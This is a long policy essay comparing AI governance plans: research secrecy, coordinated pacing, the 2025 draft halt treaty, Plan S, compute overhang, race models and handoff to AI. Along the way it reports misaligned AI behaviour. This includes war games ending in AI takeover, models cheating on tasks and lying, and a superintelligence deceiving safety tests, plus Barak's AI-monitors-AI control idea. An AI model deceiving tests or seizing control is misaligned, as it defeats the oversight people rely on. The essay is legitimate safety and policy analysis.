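Publishing AI research helps anyone who wants to cheat on an agreement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post feared that researchers would eventually find a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, making controls on large data centres useless. This reader would restrict what AI researchers can publish, as America has done with military radar since the Second World War, and would have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories.

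The team replied that Plan A already tries to slow the discovery of new methods. Companies have much less reason to look for methods that they have to publish, because they can't keep the advantage. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's safety claims were true.

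Another reader found a weakness in the secrecy proposal. If American and Chinese officials both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it secretly. The public would be safer from terrorists, but the two governments would lose the ability to check each other, which the deal depends on.

Because publication is hard to reverse, governments could start by publishing safety methods and basic facts about each training run, and show the more dangerous details only to inspectors. This would give up some of the benefits Kokotajlo wants, particularly scrutiny by rival companies, but governments could still publish everything once they were less worried about secret projects.

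### Where coordinated pacing ends

If Washington and Beijing both announced that they would halve the speed of AI research, but neither let the other check, the result would be two separate national slowdowns. Each government would go slowly only while it trusted the other or had a comfortable lead. For an agreement to count as verified, each side must be likely to discover a serious violation before the violator gains much from it. Spies and satellites might provide enough information for this without formal inspections.

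Counting chips may not be enough to pace AI development well. In one of Kokotajlo's war games, governments limited the compute used for AI but couldn't see what companies did with it, so they kept the limits very tight and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration later removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. He recalls roughly two games that ended this way. This was still coordinated pacing, but a poor form of it, because the governments couldn't distinguish dangerous research from useful research.

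Coordinated pacing is harder to distinguish from a halt. Plan A's 2035 pause has no end date and could last indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. But the members are still working to meet a condition for resuming development, with AIs doing much of the research.

That could change without anyone amending the agreement. One country might keep refusing to raise the ceiling, or the standard of proof might rise each time researchers came close to meeting it. A wait until 2100, which Alexander is willing to accept, would fit the label only loosely. A useful test is whether the members can say what evidence would persuade them to raise the ceiling, and whether they are still paying people to look for it.

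## An indefinite international halt

A halt bans any advance in the most capable AI until some stated condition holds. It has no end date, unlike a short pause such as the roughly six months in which Plan A's governments install their monitoring equipment. Under coordinated pacing, countries expect to keep raising the ceiling on AI capabilities unless they have a reason to stop, whereas under a halt anyone who wants to raise it has to show that the danger has passed.

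Larsen defines Plan S as a halt that should last at least a few years, but does not specify what would end it. Governments might wait for progress in alignment, for lie detectors, for uploads (working copies of human minds on computers) or for people with enhanced intelligence. These conditions imply halts of very different lengths. A government waiting for better alignment research might plan for ten years. Some readers of *AI 2040* expect embryo engineering to raise human intelligence within a couple of decades, but the children would need about twenty more years to grow up and start work, so a government waiting for them would have to plan for about forty.

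### Building the off switch first

Some campaigners, such as Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, want governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for another warning shot. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch and Halt scenario has two stages, first an off switch and then a halt. *Summary AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an outside digest of their paper, describes the off switch as the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut AI systems down and confirm that nobody is developing dangerous AI elsewhere. Countries could build it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary.

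*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes". It criticizes people who admit that survival might require restraint but refuse to prepare for it, since in those cases their plan is in effect to die. The AI company employees who signed July's public letter asked for a similar option. Building the system first makes sense because governments might need years to register chips and train inspectors, while frightened leaders could decide to use it within days. They could also decide not to, and a country that was ahead at the time would have the most reason to refuse.

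### The 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with the argument, from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last for decades.

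The draft mainly limits the compute used for training. Its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only methods on an official list |
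| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests |

These limits are low. According to the figures in *AI 2027*, GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the level of strong models from mid-2025 to leave a margin for better methods. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

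People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and governments couldn't take back the many that anyone could download. The separate limit on further training would keep people from improving existing models much.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore very unlikely to break the ban by accident, and anyone trying to break it with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need a long time.

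The ban on research is harder to defend, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or that could defeat the inspections, mainly because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, governments would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster allowed from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to keep the same protection, and eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little hardware that the chip rules wouldn't cover it.

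Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. That makes enforcement more practical, but governments would be monitoring particular people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

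The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. They would try to get every other country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning those that refused. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities. If a country or a rogue group kept working towards superintelligence, the members could escalate to disrupting the project. This would resemble the sabotage in Plan B, except that the countries doing it would have stopped their own development.

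The halt has to cover nearly the whole world because a narrower one would gain only a short time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between only the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Under the proposed conditions for lifting the ban, alignment researchers would need a record of success lasting years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are much less definite than the training limits, and a country that benefited from the ban could always say that the experts didn't agree enough.

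Part of the draft is out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, so that governments would only have to control training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive inspections. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its successors. A halt that began now would probably need rules about what companies could do with their existing models.

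### AI 2040's Plan S

Plan S would stop development later, when AI is more capable. According to *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, a podcast episode about the chapter, it aims to halt frontier research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres and models keep running, but nobody may train more capable models or look for better algorithms. American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's projects, and governments regulate chip production and track every advanced chip. The plan needs to cover every advanced chip factory and about 99% of the world's AI compute.

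China agrees because it already fears that America's advantage in chips will leave it behind and worries about what an American superintelligence might do to it. The chapter predicts that computer scientists will treat research on better algorithms as taboo, much as biologists treat human cloning. One of the podcast's hosts finds this implausible. Cloning a person offers most biologists very little, whereas the taboo on algorithms would cover making programs more efficient, which is a normal part of a computer scientist's job.

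Even if the plan works, progress continues at a tenth of its usual speed or less, according to the episode. At a tenth, a ten-year halt would still allow about a year's worth of normal progress, which is a lot if an unrestricted takeoff would last only about a year.

### Why some people would stop

The main argument for a halt is that alignment may be too hard for present methods. An AI's goals come from training and are stored in up to trillions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret, rather than in code that engineers can correct. In 2025, Scher and colleagues pointed out that developers still couldn't reliably stop users from bypassing safeguards or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying. Superintelligence would be harder to align, and if the attempt failed, people might not survive to try again.

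Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project would have expert-level AIs do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this, because the first such systems might not be able to solve the problem and a more capable system would be more dangerous to use. Nate Soares, in a statement Zvi reproduces, also expects the humans working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. The correct answer may be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and Soares thinks people would probably carry on anyway.

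This is a reasonable worry about Plan A, in which governments and companies would have spent years preparing to continue. But it is hard to test. If any apparent success might be another wrong answer, it isn't clear what evidence could end the halt. The draft's requirement for years of success on alignment problems partly solves this, though the evidence would still come from weaker systems.

Some people would object to superintelligence even if researchers solved alignment, because they don't want AI systems to end up in charge. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids this outcome and isn't at least as bad. In the comments on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a supporter of Plan S calls a handoff in barely over a decade abhorrent. People who hold this view object to the outcome Plan A would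 produce if it succeeded.

A halt may also be harder to botch than Plan A. One reader of *AI 2040* imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that made its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, although its scores on the usual tests don't show it, and they complain to the American regulator that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. Under Plan A, officials would have to decide whether this was a violation while handling similar complaints about models from Europe and Brazil. Under a halt, the model wouldn't have been trained unless it was small or its methods were on the official list.

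The rule is simpler at the frontier than elsewhere. The draft says its definition of AI may be too broad and might need changes to exclude spellcheckers. Officials would also have to decide which medical models deserve an exception and when a paper on efficient software counts as banned research. Still, a mistaken refusal would usually mean losing a useful product, which is less serious than approving a dangerous model.

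### What could go wrong

The AI Futures Project thinks a halt could plausibly collapse within a decade. The world might then be in a better position than before, or it might be at war or have a large stock of idle computing power. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement could fail. They describe leaders who suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to trust the inspections or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

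A halt could also make secret projects more dangerous. A member of the *AI 2040* team argues that a project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else's AI would be improving too. Under a halt, the same project might make its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient while diplomats argued about how to restart. By 2040 it could be only a few years from automating AI research, with nobody else close behind, though the team member was unsure how likely this was.

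Safety researchers would also have less to work on. How much this matters depends on when the halt begins. The 2025 draft would hold new models below the mid-2025 frontier, and they might be too simple to show the most worrying behaviour, as Amodei complained of earlier models. Plan S would leave researchers with models from about 2030, which could keep them busy for years, but they still couldn't check whether their methods worked on more capable models.

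AI companies would almost certainly fight a halt. Under Plan A they can keep improving their products, but under Plan S they could sell only the models they already had and would probably compete mostly on price. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would hurt the industry and financial markets and give up America's technological lead. Still, a ban is easier to explain to voters, and one supporter of Plan S thought that recent political momentum favoured it over Plan A.

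### How compute overhang builds up

When a halt begins, the leading companies are already training with about as many chips as they can get, so none could suddenly train much larger models. The halt stops this training, but unless it also covers chip production, factories keep supplying data centres that run existing models. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and about a thousandfold in ten. If the deal then collapsed, the owners could switch their chips from serving customers to research. Companies could make up for all the larger training runs they had missed and run far more copies of any AI able to do research.

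Larsen reports that, in the AI Futures Project's own modelling, ten times less research compute would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, ten times more compute would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months, with a range of six to fifteen weeks. A faster takeoff would leave less time to notice a problem and give each country more reason to fear being second.

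The overhang might be smaller than this, because companies would restart with old methods if the ban on algorithm research had worked, and they might have bought fewer chips once models stopped improving. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the same problem for Plan A, comparing the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings to study it from. Plan A includes a threat to destroy the extra chips if the deal collapses. A halt would need to include the same threat or stop the chips from accumulating.

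### The case that this is a bad time to stop

Overhang is also part of a broader argument against pausing. Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in a March 2026 essay in the newsletter *Threading the Needle*. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply, summarises the argument as saying that AI is going fairly well, all things considered, with very little compute overhang, several developers sharing the frontier, and liberal democracies controlling the chip supply chain. On this view, if governments stopped now, they would probably resume later from a worse position, so stopping would be a blunder.

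The critic replies that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a random draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which would make things worse seven times out of ten if the present situation is better than 70% of them. But a treaty's outcome isn't random, because the countries that write it can limit chip production and researchers can use the time to make progress on safety. The lack of overhang is therefore a better argument against a badly designed halt than against every halt.

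Leicht's point about the supply chain is harder to answer. China would have strong reasons to build its own advanced chip industry during a halt, and after ten years the democracies might have lost the supply-chain advantage they can use in negotiations today. Production limits could prevent this only if China accepted them for its own factories. Leicht also expects a pause to appeal to the more radical wings of both American parties but not to centrist politicians, which would make a ban hard to pass and perhaps harder to keep after an election.

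### Fewer chips, or Plan A*

The most direct way to prevent an overhang is to make fewer chips. Larsen suggests "GPU arms control", in which countries limit their total stock of AI chips or the number they add each year. Countries could do this alongside a halt or instead of one.

Some readers of *AI 2040* would go further and dismantle the most advanced chip factories and the machines that print the circuits. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and were optimistic that inspections and enforcement would stop cheating. A member of the *AI 2040* team thought dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that it would make any hidden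 chips more valuable.

Plan A*, which resembles Tom Davidson's alternative to Plan A, restricts the supply of chips but lets researchers keep improving algorithms. Larsen estimates that stretching a one-year takeoff by the 15 to 30 years that one supporter hopes for would require roughly 30 to 80 times less compute. Plan A* isn't strictly a halt, because AI keeps improving, but it could delay superintelligence for as long as a halt would. Limits on compute would avoid a ban on research, and Larsen thinks they would be easier to enforce than *AI 2040*'s version of Plan A.

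| Arrangement | Chips | Algorithms | What a collapse would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 draft | Production continues under monitoring | Ban on research towards superintelligence | More chips, older methods |
| Plan S with tight production limits | Few or no extra chips | Ban on research | About the same chips and methods as before |
| Dismantled supply chain | The stock shrinks as chips wear out | Ban, if part of a halt | Years of rebuilding before a full race |
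| Plan A* | Heavy restrictions on supply | Slower progress | Few chips, better methods |

Plan A* has its own kind of overhang. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would be 243 times more efficient after five years, although a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow this progress. Anyone who then escaped the limits on chips could use all those improvements at once. A halt avoids this only if the research ban works, and governments have much less experience controlling ideas than factories.

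### Halting before or after Plan A

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S, and Larsen lists it among the plans that could rival Plan A. According to Zvi, the team doesn't recommend a halt, because countries would be hard to persuade and the agreement would be unstable. Under Plan A, people have a reason to support the deal because AI keeps improving and they share in the economic growth. The podcast's hosts report that the team thinks Plan A might be better in the long term and suspects that a halt would only postpone it. After a decade without progress, governments would still have to decide how to restart safely, and they might choose much the same inspections and gradual increases as under Plan A.

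Soares suggests the reverse, that warning signs from Plan A could persuade world leaders to halt, but only if humanity were especially competent and lucky. The inspectors and chip records would already be in place, so governments could stop development much faster than they could today. But if the warning came in the mid-2030s, AI as capable as human experts would already be doing much of the world's work. A halt could let those systems keep running, as Plan S does, unless the warning was about them.

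## The assumptions that put a plan in one category or another

Dario Amodei rejects a pause in AI development and Eli Lifland wants one as soon as possible, largely because they disagree about how long the safety work will take. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That change in belief would move his plan from national pacing to something close to a halt, even if his view of China stayed the same.

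The case for Plan A assumes that the leader of a race will be only slightly ahead, that rivals can catch each other cheating, that takeoff will be fast, that alignment will take years but not forever, and that people will eventually accept a handoff. Someone who drops any one of these assumptions may end up with a different plan.

### Competition and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known simple model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

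Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays out of the race as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can choose a safety level of up to

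s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the case where every team knows every capability. The table works it out for several leads.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff from overtaking or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
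| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 |

A government can therefore make the leader safer by lengthening the lead, as supporters of a national project want to do, or by lowering enmity, which is closer to what a treaty does. Sabotage affects both. In the first and third rows, a campaign that doubles the lead but also doubles enmity leaves the risk unchanged. Only the follower's enmity matters in the derivation. If America leads, its safety depends on how much China fears an American victory, so an American promise to share the benefits could help even if Americans remain very suspicious of China.

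More competitors usually make disaster more likely. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. That supports a single national project, or the international one that Parikh calls coproduction, and counts against Plan A, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

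The result about information is also a problem for Plan A, which calls for publishing nearly everything. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to take a given risk.

The best reply is that the model describes teams that choose their own safety levels, whereas a treaty would set a common limit. The same information that helps a racing team decide how much safety to give up would also help inspectors enforce that limit. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move the teams away from the race's usual outcome. But if such a treaty collapsed, many companies would be close together in the race and well informed about one another, which is one of the most dangerous situations in the model.

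Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams, unlike those in the model, have uncertain information, differ in their levels of enmity, don't know exactly how safe they are and adjust to one another over time. The model also doesn't represent time, so safety researchers can't learn anything during a delay, and a leader can't go fast early and slow down later. It leaves out the theft of models and attacks on data centres. It assumes that every team agrees on how much risk cutting precautions adds, although much of the real argument is about that. A lead of 0.4 in the model doesn't correspond to any number of months, so the formula can show the direction of a change's effect but not whether America's present lead is long enough.

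Theft could suddenly turn a long lead into a short one. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview (Patel, 2026) that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Someone who thinks security is already good can reasonably favour Plan C or C+, but anyone who agrees with Christiano about theft has to fix security first or find a plan that doesn't depend on a lead.

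### Whether a deal would hold

An agreement can survive some cheating if the other members can discover it and respond before the cheat gains much. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, for example, limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors didn't have to catch every violation immediately, because other governments would still have months to react.

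For AI, the equivalent is the time a secret project would need to reach a dangerous capability. If inspectors took six months to find a project and governments took another six to stop it, a deal could work against a project that needed two years, but not against one that was already automating AI research and was three months from superintelligence. Whether cheating can be detected in time therefore depends partly on when the deal starts. Someone who trusts the inspectors but thinks takeoff has already begun may still prefer a complete stop, because it gives cheats less to build on.

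How long a deal would last is a separate matter. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It took effect in 2011, and the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. The inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, although it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 after 15 years, about nine of them with inspections.

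The Iran deal did not last as long. Iran began carrying it out in January 2016, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway, because he thought the terms were bad. Iran started to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with a maximum of about 20% before the deal.

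New START shows that hostile nuclear powers can let each other's inspectors into very sensitive sites for years. The Iran deal shows that good verification doesn't protect an agreement from a government that no longer wants it. Legal form may have mattered too. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, whereas the Iran deal was never a ratified treaty, so a new president could leave it easily. An AI agreement that depended on the personal relationship between two leaders would have the same weakness.

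Both agreements also dealt with things that inspectors can count or weigh. A new idea can make a fixed stock of AI chips much more useful, but it won't make a warhead ten times more powerful. On the other hand, an AI deal would cover far more of the economy, so businesses and voters might have more reason to defend it once they had adapted.

Plan A's deal has to last from 2029 until about 2040. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57% chance of surviving all 11 years. At 10% a year, that falls to about 31%. Two precedents are too few to show which figure is closer, but at either rate a collapse is likely enough that the state of the world afterward matters a lot. Iran ended up enriching uranium to a higher level than before its deal, and an AI agreement that let chips accumulate could also leave its members in a more dangerous race than the one they had escaped.

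People who are pessimistic about detection tend to favour deterrence or a national slowdown. Those who trust inspections but doubt that deals last have good reason to prefer limits on chip supply, or at least Plan A's threat to destroy compute. For those who strongly believe both that detection works and that deals last, the main candidates are Plan A and Plan S, and the choice between them depends on other assumptions.

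### How fast AI is improving

Fast progress makes almost every plan harder, but people often conflate two claims about it. The first is that AI will soon be able to automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence strongly supports the first claim and moderately supports the second.

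The report in Davidson's title is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, had deep access to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. METR's team thought AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

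Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so doubling it without adding chips any faster would require discovering better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of effective labour, so doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because the easiest ideas go first, Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

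Cotra says that if this feedback keeps strengthening, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition is the weak point of the argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for crediting automation. Davidson also points out that a large speedup leads to an intelligence explosion only if better AI produces enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner, even with the same number of chips.

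A second set of evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. The text here was code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models hadn't trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

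That doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

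*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden change. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using chips it already had. If so, the jump is mostly catching up, and the line should flatten again. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis that others need to beat.

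This is a good reason not to extrapolate OpenAI's line very far, but it doesn't explain the doubling at Anthropic, which used a different measure. Together, the two sets of evidence are strong evidence that progress accelerated in 2026 and weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which should eventually help people tell a catch-up at one company from a trend across the industry.

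Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among those who expect slower AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil puts a 10–20% chance on an intelligence explosion within three years driven by better software alone. That would require AI to keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real data, with improvements continuing for many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to expect this. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects faster progress to solve present weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data models need to learn.

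Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, the year superintelligence arrives under Plan A. On that forecast, the world has a fair chance of getting much of Plan A's extra time without a treaty. It wouldn't get Plan A's inspections or public research, and there would still be a 50% chance of full automation before 2040. But a treaty meant mainly to prevent superintelligence in 2030 is less useful to someone who doesn't expect it then, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

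The advice depends on how soon automation arrives and whether it causes an explosion, both of which are uncertain. If automation is near and likely to cause an explosion, governments have little time to do anything except pause and negotiate. If it is near but progress stays gradual afterwards, national safety rules have a better chance of keeping up. If it is distant but likely to be explosive, governments should prepare inspections and legal powers now and use them later. Incremental policy works best when automation is both distant and gradual, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

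Patel was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on. Both think that even a 20% chance of an explosion makes the situation strange enough to need a serious plan. Both also think America should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty later. They think the speed of progress matters more for when to slow down than for whether to prepare.

### How hard alignment is

Harder alignment strengthens the case for pacing only up to a point. Suppose the choice is between a one-year race and ten years of pacing, and researchers need time with fairly capable models before they can align superintelligence. If they need six months, even the race leaves enough time. If they need five years, only pacing leaves enough time. If they need 50 years, both fail, and pacing mainly postpones the disaster.

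Pacing makes the largest difference when alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment is easy, ordinary testing and correction produce AI that does what its developers want. The remaining danger then depends mostly on who those developers are, and a supporter of national advantage can argue that the most trustworthy country should build superintelligence first. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who builds it first, because nobody would control the result. A halt then makes more sense than a gradually rising ceiling on capabilities.

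The case for pacing is weaker if alignment is easy, but it doesn't disappear. A world with perfectly obedient AI could still suffer a coup or a war, and it would have to adapt very quickly to new weapons and the loss of many jobs. If superintelligence were only a year or two away, those dangers alone might justify a slowdown.

The case where alignment is hard is also less simple than the example suggests, because nobody knows in advance how many years researchers will need to solve it. A slow programme could reveal that the problem is harder than expected while there is still time to stop. Plan A handles this reasonably well in principle, since its 2035 pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Someone who trusts governments to keep waiting can therefore support Plan A even if they think alignment may be extremely hard. Nate Soares doesn't trust them to do so, which is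 one of his main reasons for preferring a halt.

Current evidence gives little support for the easy end. In Patel's interview, Christiano says that fixing the ways models cheat during training should help with the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The approaches probably wouldn't fail independently, because a superintelligence able to deceive one kind of test might well deceive the others. Several approaches with a 40% chance each may therefore not add up to a good chance, as they would if their failures were independent. Christiano says the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

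Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how reassuring it is that present models mostly seem nice. Someone who expects this niceness to last can accept a faster plan. The niceness of present models is evidence about models that people can still test and correct, but much weaker evidence about systems that greatly outnumber humans and no longer need their approval.

### Where the plan is supposed to end

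Two people who agree about all these facts can still choose different plans because they want different futures. By late 2026, people in San Francisco were using the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should, or inevitably will, let AI systems take charge of its future. Plan A and Greenblatt's Plan C both end with a handoff, but Plan C reaches it much sooner and with less evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

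Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to rule by a benevolent AI even if everyone survives the transition. During three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo met several people who regarded this as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who was building such systems at a large AI company, didn't prefer this future but could see no other once superintelligence existed. Teslo asks what democracy would mean under such rule, and when most of humanity would get to consent to it. These conversations can't show how common the view is, but the question about consent applies either way.

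Teslo reads a recent essay by Scott Alexander as favouring the most complete handoff, in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is aligned and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI is aligned. A supporter of Plan A could reply that its handoff comes after many years of research and leaves ordinary policy with humans, at least at first. That is a much better process than a quick handoff during a race, but it doesn't address the objection to giving up control at all.

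The companies mostly say they don't want a handoff either. Mowshowitz reports denials from Amodei and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and criticism of the idea from executives at rival companies. He concludes that "The Plan is No Plan", because he thinks company leaders know a handoff would be deeply unpopular but have nothing better to offer.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes one of the more developed alternatives. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak also thinks humans will quickly lose control on the current path. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or impose one. Lasting human control therefore also requires pacing, perhaps for much longer than a plan that ends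 in a handoff does.

It would also require limits on how people use AI. An OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes says that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up giving more and more of themselves to AI because doing so is the best predictor of success. If that is right, a government could forbid a formal handoff and still lose control through thousands of useful delegations. Some delegation is harmless, and Mowshowitz says his coding assistant already makes decisions for him. The danger depends mainly on whether people could take the authority back. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to report how much of the relevant work they have automated, so that governments can at least see how far delegation has gone.

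People who want lasting human control and people who accept an eventual handoff could both support Plan A until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They would then disagree about whether the ceiling on AI capability should ever rise again. If it stayed there permanently, Plan A would become a halt, though at a much higher level of capability than the 2025 draft treaty would allow. Someone who thinks expert-level AI is already too capable for humans to control would need the halt to come earlier.

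### From assumptions to plans

Each row of the table changes one assumption. No single row determines a plan's category, because a strong view on another question can outweigh it.

| If a person assumes that... | the case grows for... | mainly because... |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is far ahead and can protect its models | Plan C or C+ | It can slow down without losing first place |
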